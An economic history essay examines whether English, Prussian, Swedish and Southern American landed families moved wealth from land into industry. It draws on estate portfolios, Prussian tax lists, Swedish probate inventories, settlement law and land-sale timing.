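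Between 1878 and 1893 the Earl of Leicester cut his tenants' rents by an average of 43%, and in 1884 he was worrying that his heir could not afford to live at Holkham if the estate's net income fell below £30,000 a year. He bought more British railway stock, then invested in railways, banks, mines and government stock in Australia, Canada, South Africa and South America. He also bought shares in American railways, which Dale finds ironic because those railways carried the cheap grain that was ruining English farming. The shares were a sensible hedge for Leicester, because the grain traffic that pushed down his rents also helped to pay his dividends.

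Leicester spent £553,157 on securities over his lifetime. Dale assumes that they paid 5%, which would have brought in about £25,600 in 1901, compared with a net profit of £18,218 from the estate. If Leicester still held what he had bought, the securities would have earned more than the estate at any average return above 3.6%.

But he also kept investing in land, spending £558,156 between 1841 and 1891 to improve and enlarge the estate. That was almost exactly what he put into securities over his whole life.

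The Strodes of Devon had much less to invest and gave up land more decisively. They had lived at Newnham Park since the fifteenth century, and in 1873 they owned just under 2,800 acres with rents of £2,726 a year. Like larger owners, they first invested close to home, in a mine at Tavistock and in a mineral railway that crossed their land. They began selling single farms in the early 1880s, and in the summer of 1919 they auctioned land with a reserve value of £43,095, mostly to the farmers who rented it. By 1920 they had two or three hundred acres left.

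In January 1920 George Sidney Strode told his broker to invest £22,000 of the family's money in eleven securities. Rothery names eight of them.

| Security | Amount | Stated rate | Interest a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria state bonds | £5,000 | 3.5% | £175 |
| South Australia state bonds | £5,000 | 5% | £250 |
| New South Wales state bonds | £5,000 | 4.5% | £225 |
| Victory Bonds (British government) | £2,000 | 4.5% | £90 |
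| Melbourne Electricity Supply | £1,000 | 7% | £70 |
| Central Argentine Railway | £500 | 4% | £20 |
| Grand Trunk Railway of Canada | £500 | 4% | £20 |
| Mogyana Railways (Brazil) | £500 | 5% | £25 |

Together these investments paid about 4.5%. Rothery values the Strodes' land in 1873 at 35 times its rent, which implies a yield of 2.9% before repairs, so the move probably raised their income. It also fixed most of that income in money terms. Strode, who was also investing his own savings, wanted this. His letters show that he meant to lock the money away rather than gamble with it, and he objected when his broker suggested rubber shares.

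The £22,000 is about half of the auction's reserve value. Rothery assumes the money came from the sale, which is likely, but the letters don't show where the other half went. It may have paid off debts or gone into other investments.

### Few factories

Leicester and the Strodes both moved a good deal of money out of farming but put hardly any of it into manufacturing. Leicester's only known stakes in manufacturers were some brewery shares, £1,000 in a fertiliser company and £20 in a foundry. The Strodes' list includes no manufacturers, unless the Melbourne electricity company counts as one. Williams's son sold a smelting works. An owner could therefore escape the fall in farm rents without sharing in the growth of new industrial firms.

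"Safe fixed income" describes the Strodes' investments better than those of Leicester, who took real risks on banks and a Transvaal gold company. Nor does it describe the investments of owners such as Bridgewater, Dudley and Devonshire, who put their own capital into industry and bore the losses. But they invested mostly in mining, transport and metals, where owning land gave them an advantage. Devonshire's jute mill, which failed, was the exception.

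These landowners invested in distant businesses. A Devon squire who put £500 into a Brazilian railway could not easily inspect it. This weakens the idea that landowners avoided factories because they knew too little about them, although a lender needs to know less about a firm than a part-owner does. The portfolios fit better with another explanation, that manufacturing firms were closed to outside investors while railways and governments sold securities to anyone.

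Business families were cautious too. Rothery compares the Strodes with the Leeds business families studied by R. J. Morris, who found that manufacturers and merchants moved into safe investments as they aged. They bought local property first, then railways, and from the 1860s securities in the Empire. If men who had made their money in trade ended up with much the same portfolio as a Devon squire, an aristocratic distaste for business can't fully explain why landed families invested cautiously.

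These cases are a poor guide to what was common among landed families. Leicester's and Devonshire's papers are still at Holkham and Chatsworth because their families are still there, and a family that lost everything was less likely to keep its ledgers. Surviving archives therefore probably make landowners look more successful than they were. Devonshire could lose a fortune at Barrow and still leave a full record of it because he had so much other wealth. *Estate Management and Administration of the Family Estate* (Achira, 2001) ranks his gross rental in 1873 as the second largest in the English landed aristocracy. A squire with the Strodes' 2,800 acres who had backed the same shipyard would probably have lost his house and the records of his investment.

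## Who was rich after industrialization in Prussia, Sweden and the American South

Family archives survive mostly for families that lasted, but tax records cover everyone rich enough to pay. Prussia, the largest German state, began taxing wealth in 1895. In 1912 a former civil servant, Rudolf Martin, published a yearbook of its millionaires that gave each person's name, address, wealth and income in 1908. The authorities searched his house and for a time confiscated the manuscript. The yearbook listed about 8,000 people, who owned around a fifth of all private wealth in Prussia.

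Martin may have copied the tax returns, or he may have started from published totals and done his own research. Either way, his list is close to the official figures. Albers, Kersting and Stieglitz (2023), in *Industrialization, returns, inequality*, count 570 fortunes of 6 million marks or more on his list, compared with 558 in the tax statistics.

Martin added short biographies of the richest 500, which Albers and colleagues used to identify the source of each fortune. More than 35% were industrialists, including the Krupps, who made steel. About 20% were landowners with no coal under their estates, and most of the rest were merchants and financiers. Old urban families and owners of great estates dominated the top in 1800, but no such list exists for that year, so the landowners' decline can't be measured exactly. Farms and estates still made up about 37% of Prussian wealth on the eve of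 the First World War, so the largest fortunes had moved away from land much faster than the country as a whole.

Industry also made wealth more concentrated. Albers and colleagues compared 575 Prussian counties in 1914. They used each county's distance from coal-bearing rock to isolate the effect of industry, because coal attracted factories but had little effect on local wealth before they arrived. A ten-percentage-point increase in industry's share of employment raised the share of wealth held by a county's richest 1% by about 4.4 percentage points. *Industrialization, Wealth Concentration, and Elite Turnover* (Albers, Kersting and Stieglitz 2026), a later version of the study, adds that nobles were less dominant among the richest people in industrial counties. This could have happened without any nobles losing money, if enough newcomers became richer than they were.

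### What land and industry earned

Albers and colleagues estimated each millionaire's return by dividing his 1908 income by his wealth minus that income. Returns averaged just over 6% for industrialists and about 4% for landowners without coal. Industrial returns also varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points against 1 for land. Carl Ziese, an engineer who owned a shipyard that built warships, earned nearly 16% a year between 1896 and 1908, enough to multiply a fortune almost sixfold.

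Larger industrial fortunes earned higher returns. An industrialist with 20.1 million marks typically earned a return 0.84 percentage points higher than one with 7.4 million, while among landowners the size of the fortune made no clear difference. Albers and colleagues attribute this difference to economies of scale, because a large factory could produce more cheaply than a small one, while a large farm had little such advantage. High returns probably also explain some of the link, since a man who earned them for twenty years would end up with a large fortune.

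The two-point gap in returns between industry and land is less certain than it looks. Each return is one year's income as a share of one year's wealth, which leaves out changes in asset prices. Albers and colleagues think this omission matters little for Prussian land and makes industry look slightly worse than it was. Officials also valued land as a multiple of its income where farms rarely came up for sale. If they used a multiple of 25, an estate would show a return of about 4% however good an investment it was. An independent estimate by the historian Ulrich Pfister is also near 4%, which gives the figure some support.

 

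The 6% overstates the return a landowner gave up, because Martin's list contains only people whose businesses had succeeded and leaves out the owners of failed ironworks. A landowner who sold a farm in 1860 to back a new factory could not count on earning the average return of men who would be among the 500 richest half a century later, and he might have done as badly as the Duke of Devonshire did at Barrow.

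Albers and colleagues conclude from Martin's descriptions that landowners and industrialists alike kept most of their wealth in one kind of asset. They cite the historian Hans-Ulrich Wehler's view that rural landowners' status depended on their land. Factory owners often found it hard to diversify because the public could not trade shares in their firms. Bertha Krupp, the richest person in Germany, had inherited all the shares in her family's company, and landowners with spare cash could not buy any on the market.

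### A simulation of families that stayed in land

To see how much the gap in returns could matter over a century, Albers and colleagues simulated 1,125,000 households. They assume that 60% live hand to mouth and never accumulate wealth. In the rest, each person draws a rate of return at birth, keeps it for a working life of 45 years and leaves everything to an only child. Wealth passes from generation n to the next according to

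wₙ₊₁ = αₙwₙ + βₙ

Here w is the wealth a person starts with, α is the factor by which that wealth grows after spending, and β is what the person adds from earnings. For a large fortune, β hardly matters. The values of α multiply down the generations, so a family that gets high returns three generations in a row ends up much richer than one that gets them only once.

Until 1800 every family with wealth owns land and earns about 4% on average. Industry then opens, with an average return of 6.5%, which is the figure from Martin's list plus an allowance for rising share prices. In each generation a landowning family has a 21.4% chance of moving its whole fortune into industry, and families that move never go back. At that rate 38% of families have moved after two generations and 51% after three. The year 1914 falls about halfway between the second and third generations.

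The last ingredient is the advantage of size. An heir in industry has his return adjusted by

(p − 0.5) × 2.15 percentage points

where p is his rank by inherited wealth among new industrialists, from 0 for the poorest to 1 for the richest. The richest heir gains about 1.1 points and the poorest loses as much.

With all these features, the wealth share of the top 1% rises from 16% in 1800 to 44% in 1914. Albers and colleagues then removed one-way movement, the advantage of size, or both. Without one-way movement, every heir has a 31% chance of being in industry, whatever his parent did, which keeps the average proportion of industrial families over the period the same.

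| Version of the simulation | Rise in the top 1%'s share, 1800–1914 |
|---|---|
| Higher industrial returns only | about 15 points |
| With one-way movement | about 20 points |
| With the advantage of size | about 19 points |
| With both | 28 points |

One-way movement adds 5.1 points by itself. It adds 8.9 when the advantage of size is already present, because a family that stays in industry can use its growing fortune to earn still higher returns. It therefore accounts for 18% to 32% of the rise, depending on how one divides the 3.8 points that the two features produce only together.

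The result for 1914 is close to the roughly 45% that historians estimate for Germany, even though the simulation was not designed to match that figure. The simulated path to 1914 fits less well. *Wealth and its Distribution in Germany, 1895–2021* (Albers, Bartels and Schularick, 2026) puts the top 1%'s share of wealth at already close to half in 1895, whereas the simulated share was still rising towards 44% nearly twenty years later.

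The simulation shows what staying in land cost, but it can't explain why families stayed. Albers and colleagues chose the 21.4% so that 45% of families with wealth would be in industry by 1914, and did not base it on what landowners wanted, knew or were allowed to do. They took the 45% from the proportion of wealth-tax payers who lived in cities. This is a rough stand-in because it counts all of these city residents as industrialists, including people such as retired judges.

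A family in the model also cannot own a farm and railway shares at the same time. The version without one-way movement moves families between two undiversified fortunes, so it does not show what would have happened if landowners had diversified. The assumption that nobody leaves industry is also too strong for Britain, where the Butes sold their collieries and the younger Williams sold his smelting works.

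### Landowners with coal

The 20% figure for landowners leaves out the most successful ones, because Albers and colleagues put estates with coal in a separate category and define the traditional elite as those without it. This separation is reasonable for comparing returns, but it understates how many of the rich belonged to old landed families.

The best-known owners of coal-bearing estates were the magnates of Upper Silesia, in the far south-east of Prussia. They included the Henckel von Donnersmarcks, the princes of Pless and the Hohenlohe-Öhringens, noble families that owned mines and metalworks as well as farmland. Guido Henckel von Donnersmarck was one of the richest men in Germany. In 1914, Silesia and the industrial Rhineland had some of the most concentrated wealth in Prussia.

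These Silesian families can be compared with the Junkers, the estate owners of the Prussian east, most of whom had no coal. Both groups were landed nobles who valued rank and country life, but the Silesians went into business anyway, so those values alone were not enough to keep nobles out. The difference was the coal under their land, which suggests that opportunity mattered more than taste. But the Silesians, like the Earl of Dudley in the West Midlands, already owned that coal, so their success is weak evidence of how a Junker with only rye fields would have fared as an outside investor.

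Some members of the Prussian elite may have had a stake in factories early on. Ashraf, Cinnirella and colleagues (2024) argue in *Structural Change, Elite Capitalism, and the Emergence of Labor Emancipation* that owners of industrial capital favoured freeing the serfs, because factory work needed care that supervision and punishment could not enforce. If they are right, part of the elite gave up serf labour partly to raise the return on its industrial capital.

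### Swedish nobles and their land

Martin gave totals and short biographies, but Swedish courts kept full inventories of what nobles owned when they died, including land. In *The Wealth of the Richest*, Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues (2017) collected between 209 and 229 nobles' inventories for each of four years from 1750 to 1900, along with about 4,000 for commoners, and weighted them to represent the living population.

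Swedish nobles made up less than 0.5% of the population and held 29% of private wealth in 1750, 10% in 1850 and 5% in 1900. Bengtsson and colleagues consider their 1800 figure of 8% unreliable. The published article, *Aristocratic Wealth and Inequality in a Changing Society* (2019), gives the same shares for 1750 and 1900.

Swedish nobles' share of wealth fell by 24 percentage points between 1750 and 1900, and 19 of those points were lost by 1850, before most of Sweden's industrialization. But the share fell at a slightly faster rate after 1850, by half in fifty years compared with about two-thirds in the previous hundred, so the early losses don't show that industrialization had little effect. The 1750 figure is also uncertain because it depends heavily on one man, Johan Sack. He was 35 times as rich as the average noble, so in a sample of 209 he would account for roughly a sixth of all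 noble wealth before any weighting.

Farmers' share of wealth fell much more than nobles' in the industrial period. Between 1850 and 1900, the bourgeoisie's share rose from 31% to 57%, while peasant farmers' share fell by 21 percentage points and nobles' by 5. Part of the farmers' loss came from their shrinking numbers, but their average wealth also fell relative to everyone else's, which an aristocratic dislike of trade can't explain.

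The inventories also show that titled nobles (counts and barons) behaved differently from the untitled nobles below them. "Investments" here means loans to other people, shares, bonds and stakes in companies.

| Percentage of wealth | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titled nobles: rural property | 37 | 58 | 50 | 69 |
| Titled nobles: investments | 21 | 23 | 28 | 14 |
| Untitled nobles: rural property | 50 | 55 | 36 | 30 |
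| Untitled nobles: investments | 23 | 29 | 31 | 53 |

Thure Freidenfelt, an untitled noble who died in 1900, owned no land but left 61,797 kronor in shares, about 68 times a sawmill worker's yearly wage. The shares were in a mortgage bank, a canal, an ironworks, a tube mill, a railway and a milk seller. Few of the British landowners whose papers survive had invested in so many kinds of business.

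Yet the titled nobles, who moved further into land, stayed much richer, with about three times the average wealth of untitled nobles in 1750 and nearly five times in 1900. Rising land prices helped them. The average price of a mantal, a Swedish tax unit of farmland, quadrupled between 1850 and 1900, while consumer prices rose by 29%. Land thus gained about 2.8% a year in price on top of the income it earned, although some of that gain must reflect owners' spending on drainage and buildings. A calculation like the Prussian one, which counts only income, would miss this gain.

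The largest owners were also accumulating land. In Bengtsson and colleagues' small sample of noble landowners, the median holding hardly changed between 1800 and 1900, but the average rose from about 6 mantal to more than 10. When grain prices fell in the 1870s and 1880s, estates could switch to sugar beet, dairy and meat.

Buying shares was not necessarily a mistake for untitled nobles. Some families probably held investments because they had already lost their land or had never had any. Bengtsson and colleagues suggest that untitled nobles turned to investments because they could not buy the large, profitable estates. That reverses the usual story, in which incumbents keep the old asset and miss the new ones. Some nobles did not acquire the new assets either. By 1900, 40% of the nobles in the sample were poorer than the average Swede, up from about a tenth in 1750.

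Some great landowners did own industry. Baron Adam Reuterswärd, the second-richest noble in the 1850 sample, had about 40% of his wealth in an ironworks, and Axel Adelswärd, the third-richest in 1900, had a copper works. Both works were on the owners' estates, as in Silesia and the English coalfields.

### Planters before and after 1865

About half of all wealth in the American South before the Civil War consisted of enslaved people, whom the law treated as property. Only 21% of white households owned enslaved people. The region had few factories, and Bateman and Weiss (2002) argue in *A Deplorable Scarcity* that slavery and its consequences were not the only reason. In their account, planters hesitated to invest in risky enterprises and worried that industry would undermine their authority. That worry could keep a planter out of manufacturing even if he expected it to be profitable.

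A planter who looked only at recent returns would also have seen no need to diversify. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2019) reports that the market price of enslaved people more than doubled in the 1850s and rose twice as fast as the price of land. Among households that were equally rich in 1850, it finds that those with more of their wealth in slaves were richer by 1860. Slave prices gave no sign that buyers expected emancipation.

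Emancipation then eliminated slaveholders' wealth in enslaved people, almost everywhere without compensation. Between 1860 and 1870, the wealth of white Southern households fell by 38% at the median and 75% at the 90th percentile.

Ager and colleagues matched census records to follow hundreds of thousands of household heads through the Civil War, and then traced their sons and grandsons. They compared families at the same percentile of national wealth in 1860 who held different shares of that wealth in slaves. Families with smaller shares in slaves held more land, livestock or buildings, or, in towns, more commercial and manufacturing capital. In one version, they matched individuals to the 1860 register of slaveholders. In another, they compared families whose surnames were associated with large slaveholdings in their county with families whose surnames were not.

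Comparing Southern families with the same total wealth but different shares of it in slaves tests the effect of a concentrated portfolio better than the Prussian or Swedish data allow. Families with more of their wealth in slaves lost substantially more by 1870. But in the version that Ager and colleagues published in 2021, the sons of these families had almost entirely caught up with the comparison families by 1900, and the grandsons had fully caught up by 1940.

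The census recorded wealth only from 1850 to 1870, so recovery in later years is measured by occupation, schooling and other signs of status. A grandson with a college degree and an office job counts as a success however little he owned. Ager and colleagues found that sons tended to marry into other former slaveholding families that had lost less. They think these connections helped the sons enter new manufacturing and commercial ventures, and consider inherited business skill a less likely explanation.

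The comparison families were also Southerners, and the whole region had fallen behind. By 1870 Southerners had at least 50% less wealth than Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860, even if they were unlikely to have owned slaves. About a quarter of that gap remained among their sons in 1900 and a tenth among their grandsons in 1940. A planter's family could therefore regain its rank among Georgia families and still be poorer than a family in industrial Massachusetts that had been equally rich in 1860.

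### The same families over time

Martin's list, by contrast, records a single year, and the richest people change over time even without an industrial revolution. *The Gilded Age and Beyond* (Kalsi and Ward 2025) tracked tens of millions of Americans in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and found that most of the extremely wealthy dropped out of the top group within their lifetimes, though having a rich grandparent still greatly raised a person's chance of reaching the top 1%. With that much turnover, many of Prussia's richest landowners of 1800 would have had no descendants among the richest 500 in 1908 even if land had earned as much as steel. The higher returns in industry help explain why industrialists rather than other landowners replaced them.

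The Swedish samples have a similar limit, because each one covers a different set of people who had died, though a surname occasionally recurs. Malte Ramel was the third-richest noble in the 1750 sample, with 80% of his wealth in rural property. Hans Ramel was second in 1800, with more than 90% in land, and Otto Ramel was first in 1900, with 87% in agriculture. By the usual standard the Ramels failed to diversify over those 150 years, but their rank among the sampled nobles rose.

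Counts of old wealth can also leave out families that survived by changing their business. If a Prussian landowner's son sold the estate in 1850 and built a sugar refinery, and the grandson grew rich from it, a historian using Martin's biography of the grandson would probably class him as an industrialist. The family would then be counted as new wealth, even though it had diversified in the way critics say landowners failed to.

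## What the law allowed and when land could be sold

In England, the head of a great landed family often had no right to sell the family's land, even if he wanted to invest in industry, because strict settlement reserved the land for heirs who might not yet be born. Victorian reformers blamed these settlements for keeping land in aristocratic hands, and the same restriction could explain why landed families kept their wealth in land.

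### Three generations under a settlement

The Harwoods, an invented family, rent out 4,000 acres for £5,000 a year. In 1820 William Harwood marries, and he and his father John sign a settlement. John keeps the income for life, and William receives it after John dies. When William dies, the land goes to his eldest son, who is not yet born. If William's wife outlives him, she gets £500 a year, called a jointure. Their younger children share £15,000, called portions.

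John dies in 1835 and William becomes the life tenant. He collects the rents and chooses the farmers, but he cannot sell or mortgage the land, or grant a lease that outlasts him, unless the settlement allows it. Bogart and Richardson (2008), in *Estate Acts, 1600 to 1830*, explain that opening a mine, felling trees or turning ploughland into pasture could count as "waste", for which his successor could claim damages.

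Trustees look after the rest of the family. They may hold a 500-year lease of the estate, though they never farm it. *Property Law Reform I*, on legalblog.ie, explains that the lease gave trustees something to mortgage when they had to raise portions, the sums due to younger children. The estate therefore goes into debt whenever a Harwood has younger children, even though William himself can't borrow against it.

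When William's eldest son, Edward, turns 21 in 1843, he and his father can end the settlement together. Edward could instead wait until his father dies and then claim the land for himself. But he has no income, and William offers him an allowance if he signs a new settlement. Under its terms, Edward will become a life tenant like his father, and the land will then pass to Edward's unborn son.

About once a generation, then, a father and son had full power to sell. The Harwoods could have sold every acre in 1843 and bought railway shares. If they resettled the estate instead, they chose to do so, and the law only bound them afterwards. This weakens the legal explanation a good deal, although a couple whose first son was born late might wait forty years for the chance to sell.

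Estimates of the share of English land under settlement at its peak run from a quarter to three-quarters, so the owners of at least a quarter of the land did not face these limits. Rothery, citing the historian John Habakkuk, thinks that many gentry left their estates out of settlement, especially those with less than 6,000 acres. Comparing these families with neighbours whose land was settled would test the legal explanation, but the probate register does not show who had settled land among landowners who died before 1926.

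Prussia's version of the entail, the *Fideikommiss*, was stricter. Its founders meant it to be permanent, so fathers and sons had no regular opportunity to undo it, and the holder could not sell the land or freely borrow against it. But most Junker estates had no entail, so entails can't explain why their owners stayed in farming.

### Private Acts and mortgages

A life tenant who could not wait for his son to grow up could ask Parliament for a private Act. Parliament passed more than 3,500 of these estate acts between 1600 and 1830, most often to permit a sale. Bogart and Richardson count about 11 sale acts a year in the eighteenth century, or about 330 in a thirty-year generation. A Victorian survey that Rothery cites listed 3,817 landowners below the peerage with rents of £1,000 or more, so probably only a small minority of families used sale acts at any time.

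The conditions in these acts limited diversification more than the number of acts did. Parliament often required the family to spend the proceeds on other land of equal value and to settle that land instead. An act of 1702, for example, let trustees sell some of the Earl of Abingdon's land on these terms. This condition became more common during the eighteenth century, while sales to pay debts became less common. A family could use such an act to exchange scattered farms for nearer ones, but not for canal shares. According to UK Parliament's history of the great estates, families usually sold land to buy other land, pay debts, build mansions or make their estates easier to manage.

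Families had more success finding new uses for land they already held. The number of acts permitting long leases rose from about three a year before 1790 to six a year afterwards, and these acts clustered around London and in industrial Lancashire. An act of 1783 let Nigel Bowyer Gresley lease part of his settled estate in Staffordshire to a group of ironmasters. Bogart and Richardson argue that Parliament helped the economy by adapting property rights in this way, but they leave open how far the acts caused industrial growth and how far the acts followed it.

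F. M. L. Thompson thought the legal obstacles mattered little. *Michael Thompson* (Daunton, 2020) describes his research on the Dukes of Northumberland, who mined coal on a settled estate without difficulty. Thompson also found that life tenants could borrow from insurance companies to improve their land, once Parliament had relaxed the rules. He concluded that some owners neglected their estates because improvements paid too little. His evidence is good on what a family could do with its own land. But improvement loans put more money into farming, and a duke who could mine coal on a settled estate could not necessarily sell the land to buy shares in a cotton mill.

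Some families used private Acts to hold on to land. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the MP Arthur Arnold protested in 1881 against a bill for a heavily indebted estate of 4,000 acres. He said the bill would add to the debt and keep the land off the market.

### The Acts of 1882 and 1890

From the start of 1883, the *Settled Land Act 1882* gave life tenants a general power to sell, at the best price they could reasonably get. They could also lease land for up to 99 years for building and 60 years for mining. Rothery writes that an owner could also sell the country house if he wished, but the sale needed the trustees' consent or a court order. The *Settled Land Act, 1890* kept this rule, except for farmhouses and for houses with 25 acres or less.

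The money from a sale went to the trustees or into court rather than to the seller, but he chose how to invest it from a list of permitted uses. He received the income from these investments, as he had received the rents. The law treated the investments as land, so when he died they went to whoever would have inherited the farms.

| Use of the sale money | Position under the 1882 Act |
|---|---|
| Government securities | allowed |
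| Loans to established British and Irish railways | allowed |
| Ordinary shares in railways or industrial companies | not named; allowed only if the settlement or general trust law permitted them |
| More land, or mines convenient to the estate | allowed |
| Paying off mortgages on the estate | allowed |
| Drains, cottages, farm buildings, railways and docks that benefited the estate | allowed, if the trustees or the court approved the scheme |

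Trustees' railway loans were mostly debentures, which pay fixed interest, so the trustees had no share in the railways' growth. They could lend only to companies that had paid a dividend on their ordinary shares for the previous ten years, which limited them to railways that had already succeeded.

The Act left industrial shares off its standard list of investments but didn't ban them. A family whose lawyers had written a broad investment clause into the settlement could sell a farm and buy shares in an ironworks. How well the law explains the failure to diversify after 1882 therefore depends partly on how many settlements had such clauses, which can't be learned from the Act.

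Under the standard list, a landowner could use the proceeds from selling a farm to build a dock for his estate, but not to buy ordinary shares in somebody else's dock. Many landed families invested in roughly this way, with industrial ventures on their own land and fixed-interest securities elsewhere. The law may have encouraged this pattern, but it can't be the whole cause. The Strodes bought Argentine and Brazilian railway securities that the Act did not name, but still put most of their money into government bonds.

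A life tenant also could not use these Acts to borrow against his farms to buy shares. The 1882 Act let him mortgage land for only a few purposes, such as making up the difference in value when he exchanged one piece of land for another. The 1890 Act also let him borrow to pay off existing charges on the estate, and let him spend sale money on rebuilding the family mansion, up to half a year's rent from the estate.

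Parliament allowed more freedom in Ireland, where it was helping tenants to buy their farms. Under the *Purchase of Land (Ireland) Act, 1891*, trustees who sold settled land to a tenant could buy any securities if the next heir agreed. An Irish Act of 1903 let them buy certain securities, including bonds secured on local taxes, at the life tenant's request alone.

### Why the sales came after 1910

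Owners did not rush to sell in 1883, which suggests that the law had not been the main obstacle. Farm prices and rents were falling, and few people wanted to buy. In 1885 the eighth Duke of Marlborough, whose own estate was deep in debt, said that if there were any effective demand, "half the land of England would be in the market tomorrow".

The great wave of land sales came between 1910 and 1921, after prices had recovered. Rothery thinks that many owners had been waiting to sell since the 1890s and that their attitudes to investment hardly changed in that time. Wartime support for grain prices under the Corn Production Act encouraged buyers further, and the wave ended when Parliament repealed the Act in 1921. This fits Thompson's 1957 view that demand for land governed how much of it changed hands.

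A delay of nearly thirty years is strong evidence that something other than a lack of legal power kept owners from selling after 1882. It is weaker evidence about earlier decades, because the law was strictest when land was easiest to sell. In 1870 a life tenant could have found buyers at high prices, but unless his settlement included a power of sale, he needed his son's agreement or a private Act. By 1883 he had the legal power to sell, but the buyers had gone.

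Most buyers of land after 1910 were the tenants who already farmed it. This made land particularly hard to sell in a depression, because a landlord trying to escape falling farm incomes had to sell to people whose own farm incomes were falling. If his neighbours were selling too, their tenants would not buy his land, because they wanted the farms they already rented.

MK Heritage's *The Wakefield Estate December 4th 1920 Short Summary of Lots* records one auction from near the end of the boom. The tenant of a 231-acre farm, who had been paying £247 a year in rent, bought it for £6,250, just above the reserve price. If the seller put that sum into bonds at 4.5%, he would collect £281 a year and no longer have to pay for repairs. If the farmer borrowed the whole price at 5%, he would pay £312 a year in interest, so he had to expect good farm prices to last. Another farm, of 332 acres, had a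 reserve of £7,250, but the summary shows no price or buyer for it, which suggests that an owner could fail to sell land even in a boom.

Historians disagree about how much land changed hands. Rothery gives the accepted figure as around 6 million acres between 1910 and 1921, but notes that John Beckett and Michael Turner have questioned it and that Thompson has replied to them. The similar total in *England Changing Hands* covers only 1918 to 1921. Six million acres would be about 1.3% of England and Wales a year if spread over the twelve years, and 4% a year if it all changed hands in the last four.

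No official count of land sales exists. When an MP asked in 1907 how much farmland had been sold in the previous five years, the government had no figures and referred him to a property yearbook that listed auctions (Hansard, 1907). A later minister had no figures for sales since 1920 either (Hansard, 1928). A total built from auction reports would miss private sales, and a total of all sales could count the same land several times. In 1918, for example, an MP complained that one speculator had bought the Redesdale estate in Northumberland privately and sold it to another, who was already advertising it again (Hansard, 1918).

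Newspaper figures from the time can be very inconsistent. *Land Boom*, a 1919 press report in Papers Past, quotes a London land expert who said that 100,000 acres were changing hands every week and that the year's sales would total about £20 million. If sales continued at that rate all year, the average price would be less than £4 an acre, whereas the Wakefield tenant paid £27. At £27 an acre, £20 million would have bought only about 740,000 acres.

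The timing argument requires only that owners sold much more land after 1910 than in the 1880s. Even if the wave of sales was half the accepted size, it would still have come a generation after the law changed.

### Debt on falling land

Mortgages gave landowners another reason to delay selling. Suppose that by 1870 the Harwoods owe £60,000 at 4% interest, mostly from three generations of portions, and land sells for 30 times its yearly rent. By 1890 rents have fallen by 30%, and land sells for only 20 times the lower rent.

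| | 1870 | 1890 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rent | £5,000 | £3,500 |
| Value of the estate | £150,000 | £70,000 |
| Mortgage | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Yearly interest | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| Income left for the family | £2,600 | £1,100 |
| Value left after repaying the mortgage | £90,000 | £10,000 |

Rents have fallen by 30%, but the family's income has fallen by 58% and its net wealth by 89%, because the debt has stayed the same.

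In 1870, selling some land to reduce the 4% mortgage would have raised the family's income by £200 a year. Farms with a rent of £1,000 would have fetched £30,000, which would have saved £1,200 a year in interest. By 1890 the same farms bring in £700 and would fetch £14,000, which would save only £560. Edward now has a clear legal right to sell them, but his income would drop by £140 a year if he did. At 4% interest, selling land to repay debt raises the owner's income only if the price is more than 25 times the annual rent.

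Edward might reasonably keep the estate and hope that prices recover, but he would be betting with borrowed money. The loan was 40% of the estate's value in 1870 and is 86% in 1890. A nervous lender could demand repayment and force him to sell while prices are low. After selling everything and repaying the loan, he would have £10,000 to invest in the new economy.

Suppose instead that the Harwoods keep the estate until 1919, when rents have recovered to £4,000 and land sells for 25 times the rent. They can sell everything for £100,000, but £60,000 goes to the lender, leaving £40,000 to put into shares. A historian who knew only the sale price would greatly overestimate how much the family had left to invest.

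## Whether owners kept land for its status

Some landowners kept their land when they could have sold it at a good price, perhaps because it gave them more than rent. *Why land and landownership matters* (2020) quotes the fifteenth Earl of Derby, who owned nearly 30,000 hectares (about 70,000 acres) and in 1881 listed men's reasons for wanting land. He put political influence first, social importance second, power over tenants and the pleasure of running an estate third, living there and the sport fourth, and rent last.

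Derby was one of the richest men in Britain and could afford to put rent last. His list also doesn't show how much income anyone would give up for the other benefits. If buyers accepted a lower return in exchange for rank and influence, they should have paid more for land than for other assets with the same income, growth and risk. The return they gave up is the status premium.

A status premium on land would not by itself explain why a particular family kept it. An owner who cared only about money should have sold to someone willing to overpay for rank. Status explains why a family kept its land only if the family valued that status at least as much as buyers did.

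### What a low yield leaves out

Victorians quoted the price of land in "years' purchase", meaning the number of years' rent it would take to buy it. At Rothery's valuation of 35 years' purchase, the Strodes' Devon land yielded 2.9% in 1873. British government bonds paid about 3.2% at the time. The gap looks like a small payment for status, but rent is not the whole return on land, and the owner did not keep all of it. A fairer estimate is

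status premium = (b + k) − (1 − c)y − g

Here b is the yield on safe bonds, k is the extra return a buyer wants because land is risky and slow to sell, y is the rent yield, c is the fraction of rent spent on costs, and g is the expected yearly growth in rents.

Stead (2005) reports in *Fixed Rent Contracts in English Agriculture, 1750-1850* that the historian Avner Offer assumed management, upkeep and taxes took 25% of the rent after 1790. Deducting these costs cuts the Strodes' yield to 2.1%. Rents per acre tripled between 1790 and 1878, growing about 1.25% a year. The table shows the premium that a price of 35 years' rent would imply, given these costs and this growth rate.

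| Expected rent growth | Extra return wanted for risk and slow sale | Implied status premium |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1.1% |
| 1.25% | none | −0.2% |
| 1.25% | 1% | 0.8% |
| none | 1% | 2.1% |

On £100,000 of land, the same price could therefore mean that the owner gave up £2,100 a year for status, or that he gave up nothing and did slightly better than a bondholder. Which is true depends on what buyers expected and feared, which can't be inferred from the price. The 1.25% also overstates the gain from owning land, because some of the rise in rents was a return on drains and buildings that landlords had paid for. Rothery's 35 years is a multiple for valuing an estate rather than the price of an actual sale.

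A low rent can also make a buyer appear to have overpaid for land. Gregory Clark, who had studied English land as a status good in *Land Hunger* (1998), later used land owned by charities to estimate what farms would rent for in a competitive market. *Land rental values and the agrarian economy* (Clark 2002) notes that occupiers often paid less than this because of customary leases. Suppose a farm with a market rent of £120 a year is let for £100 and sells for £3,500. The yield is 2.9% on the actual rent but 3.4% on the market rent, and a buyer who plans to raise the rent has not overpaid. A landlord who kept rents low to please his tenants at election time paid for influence through lost rent rather than through a higher price for land.

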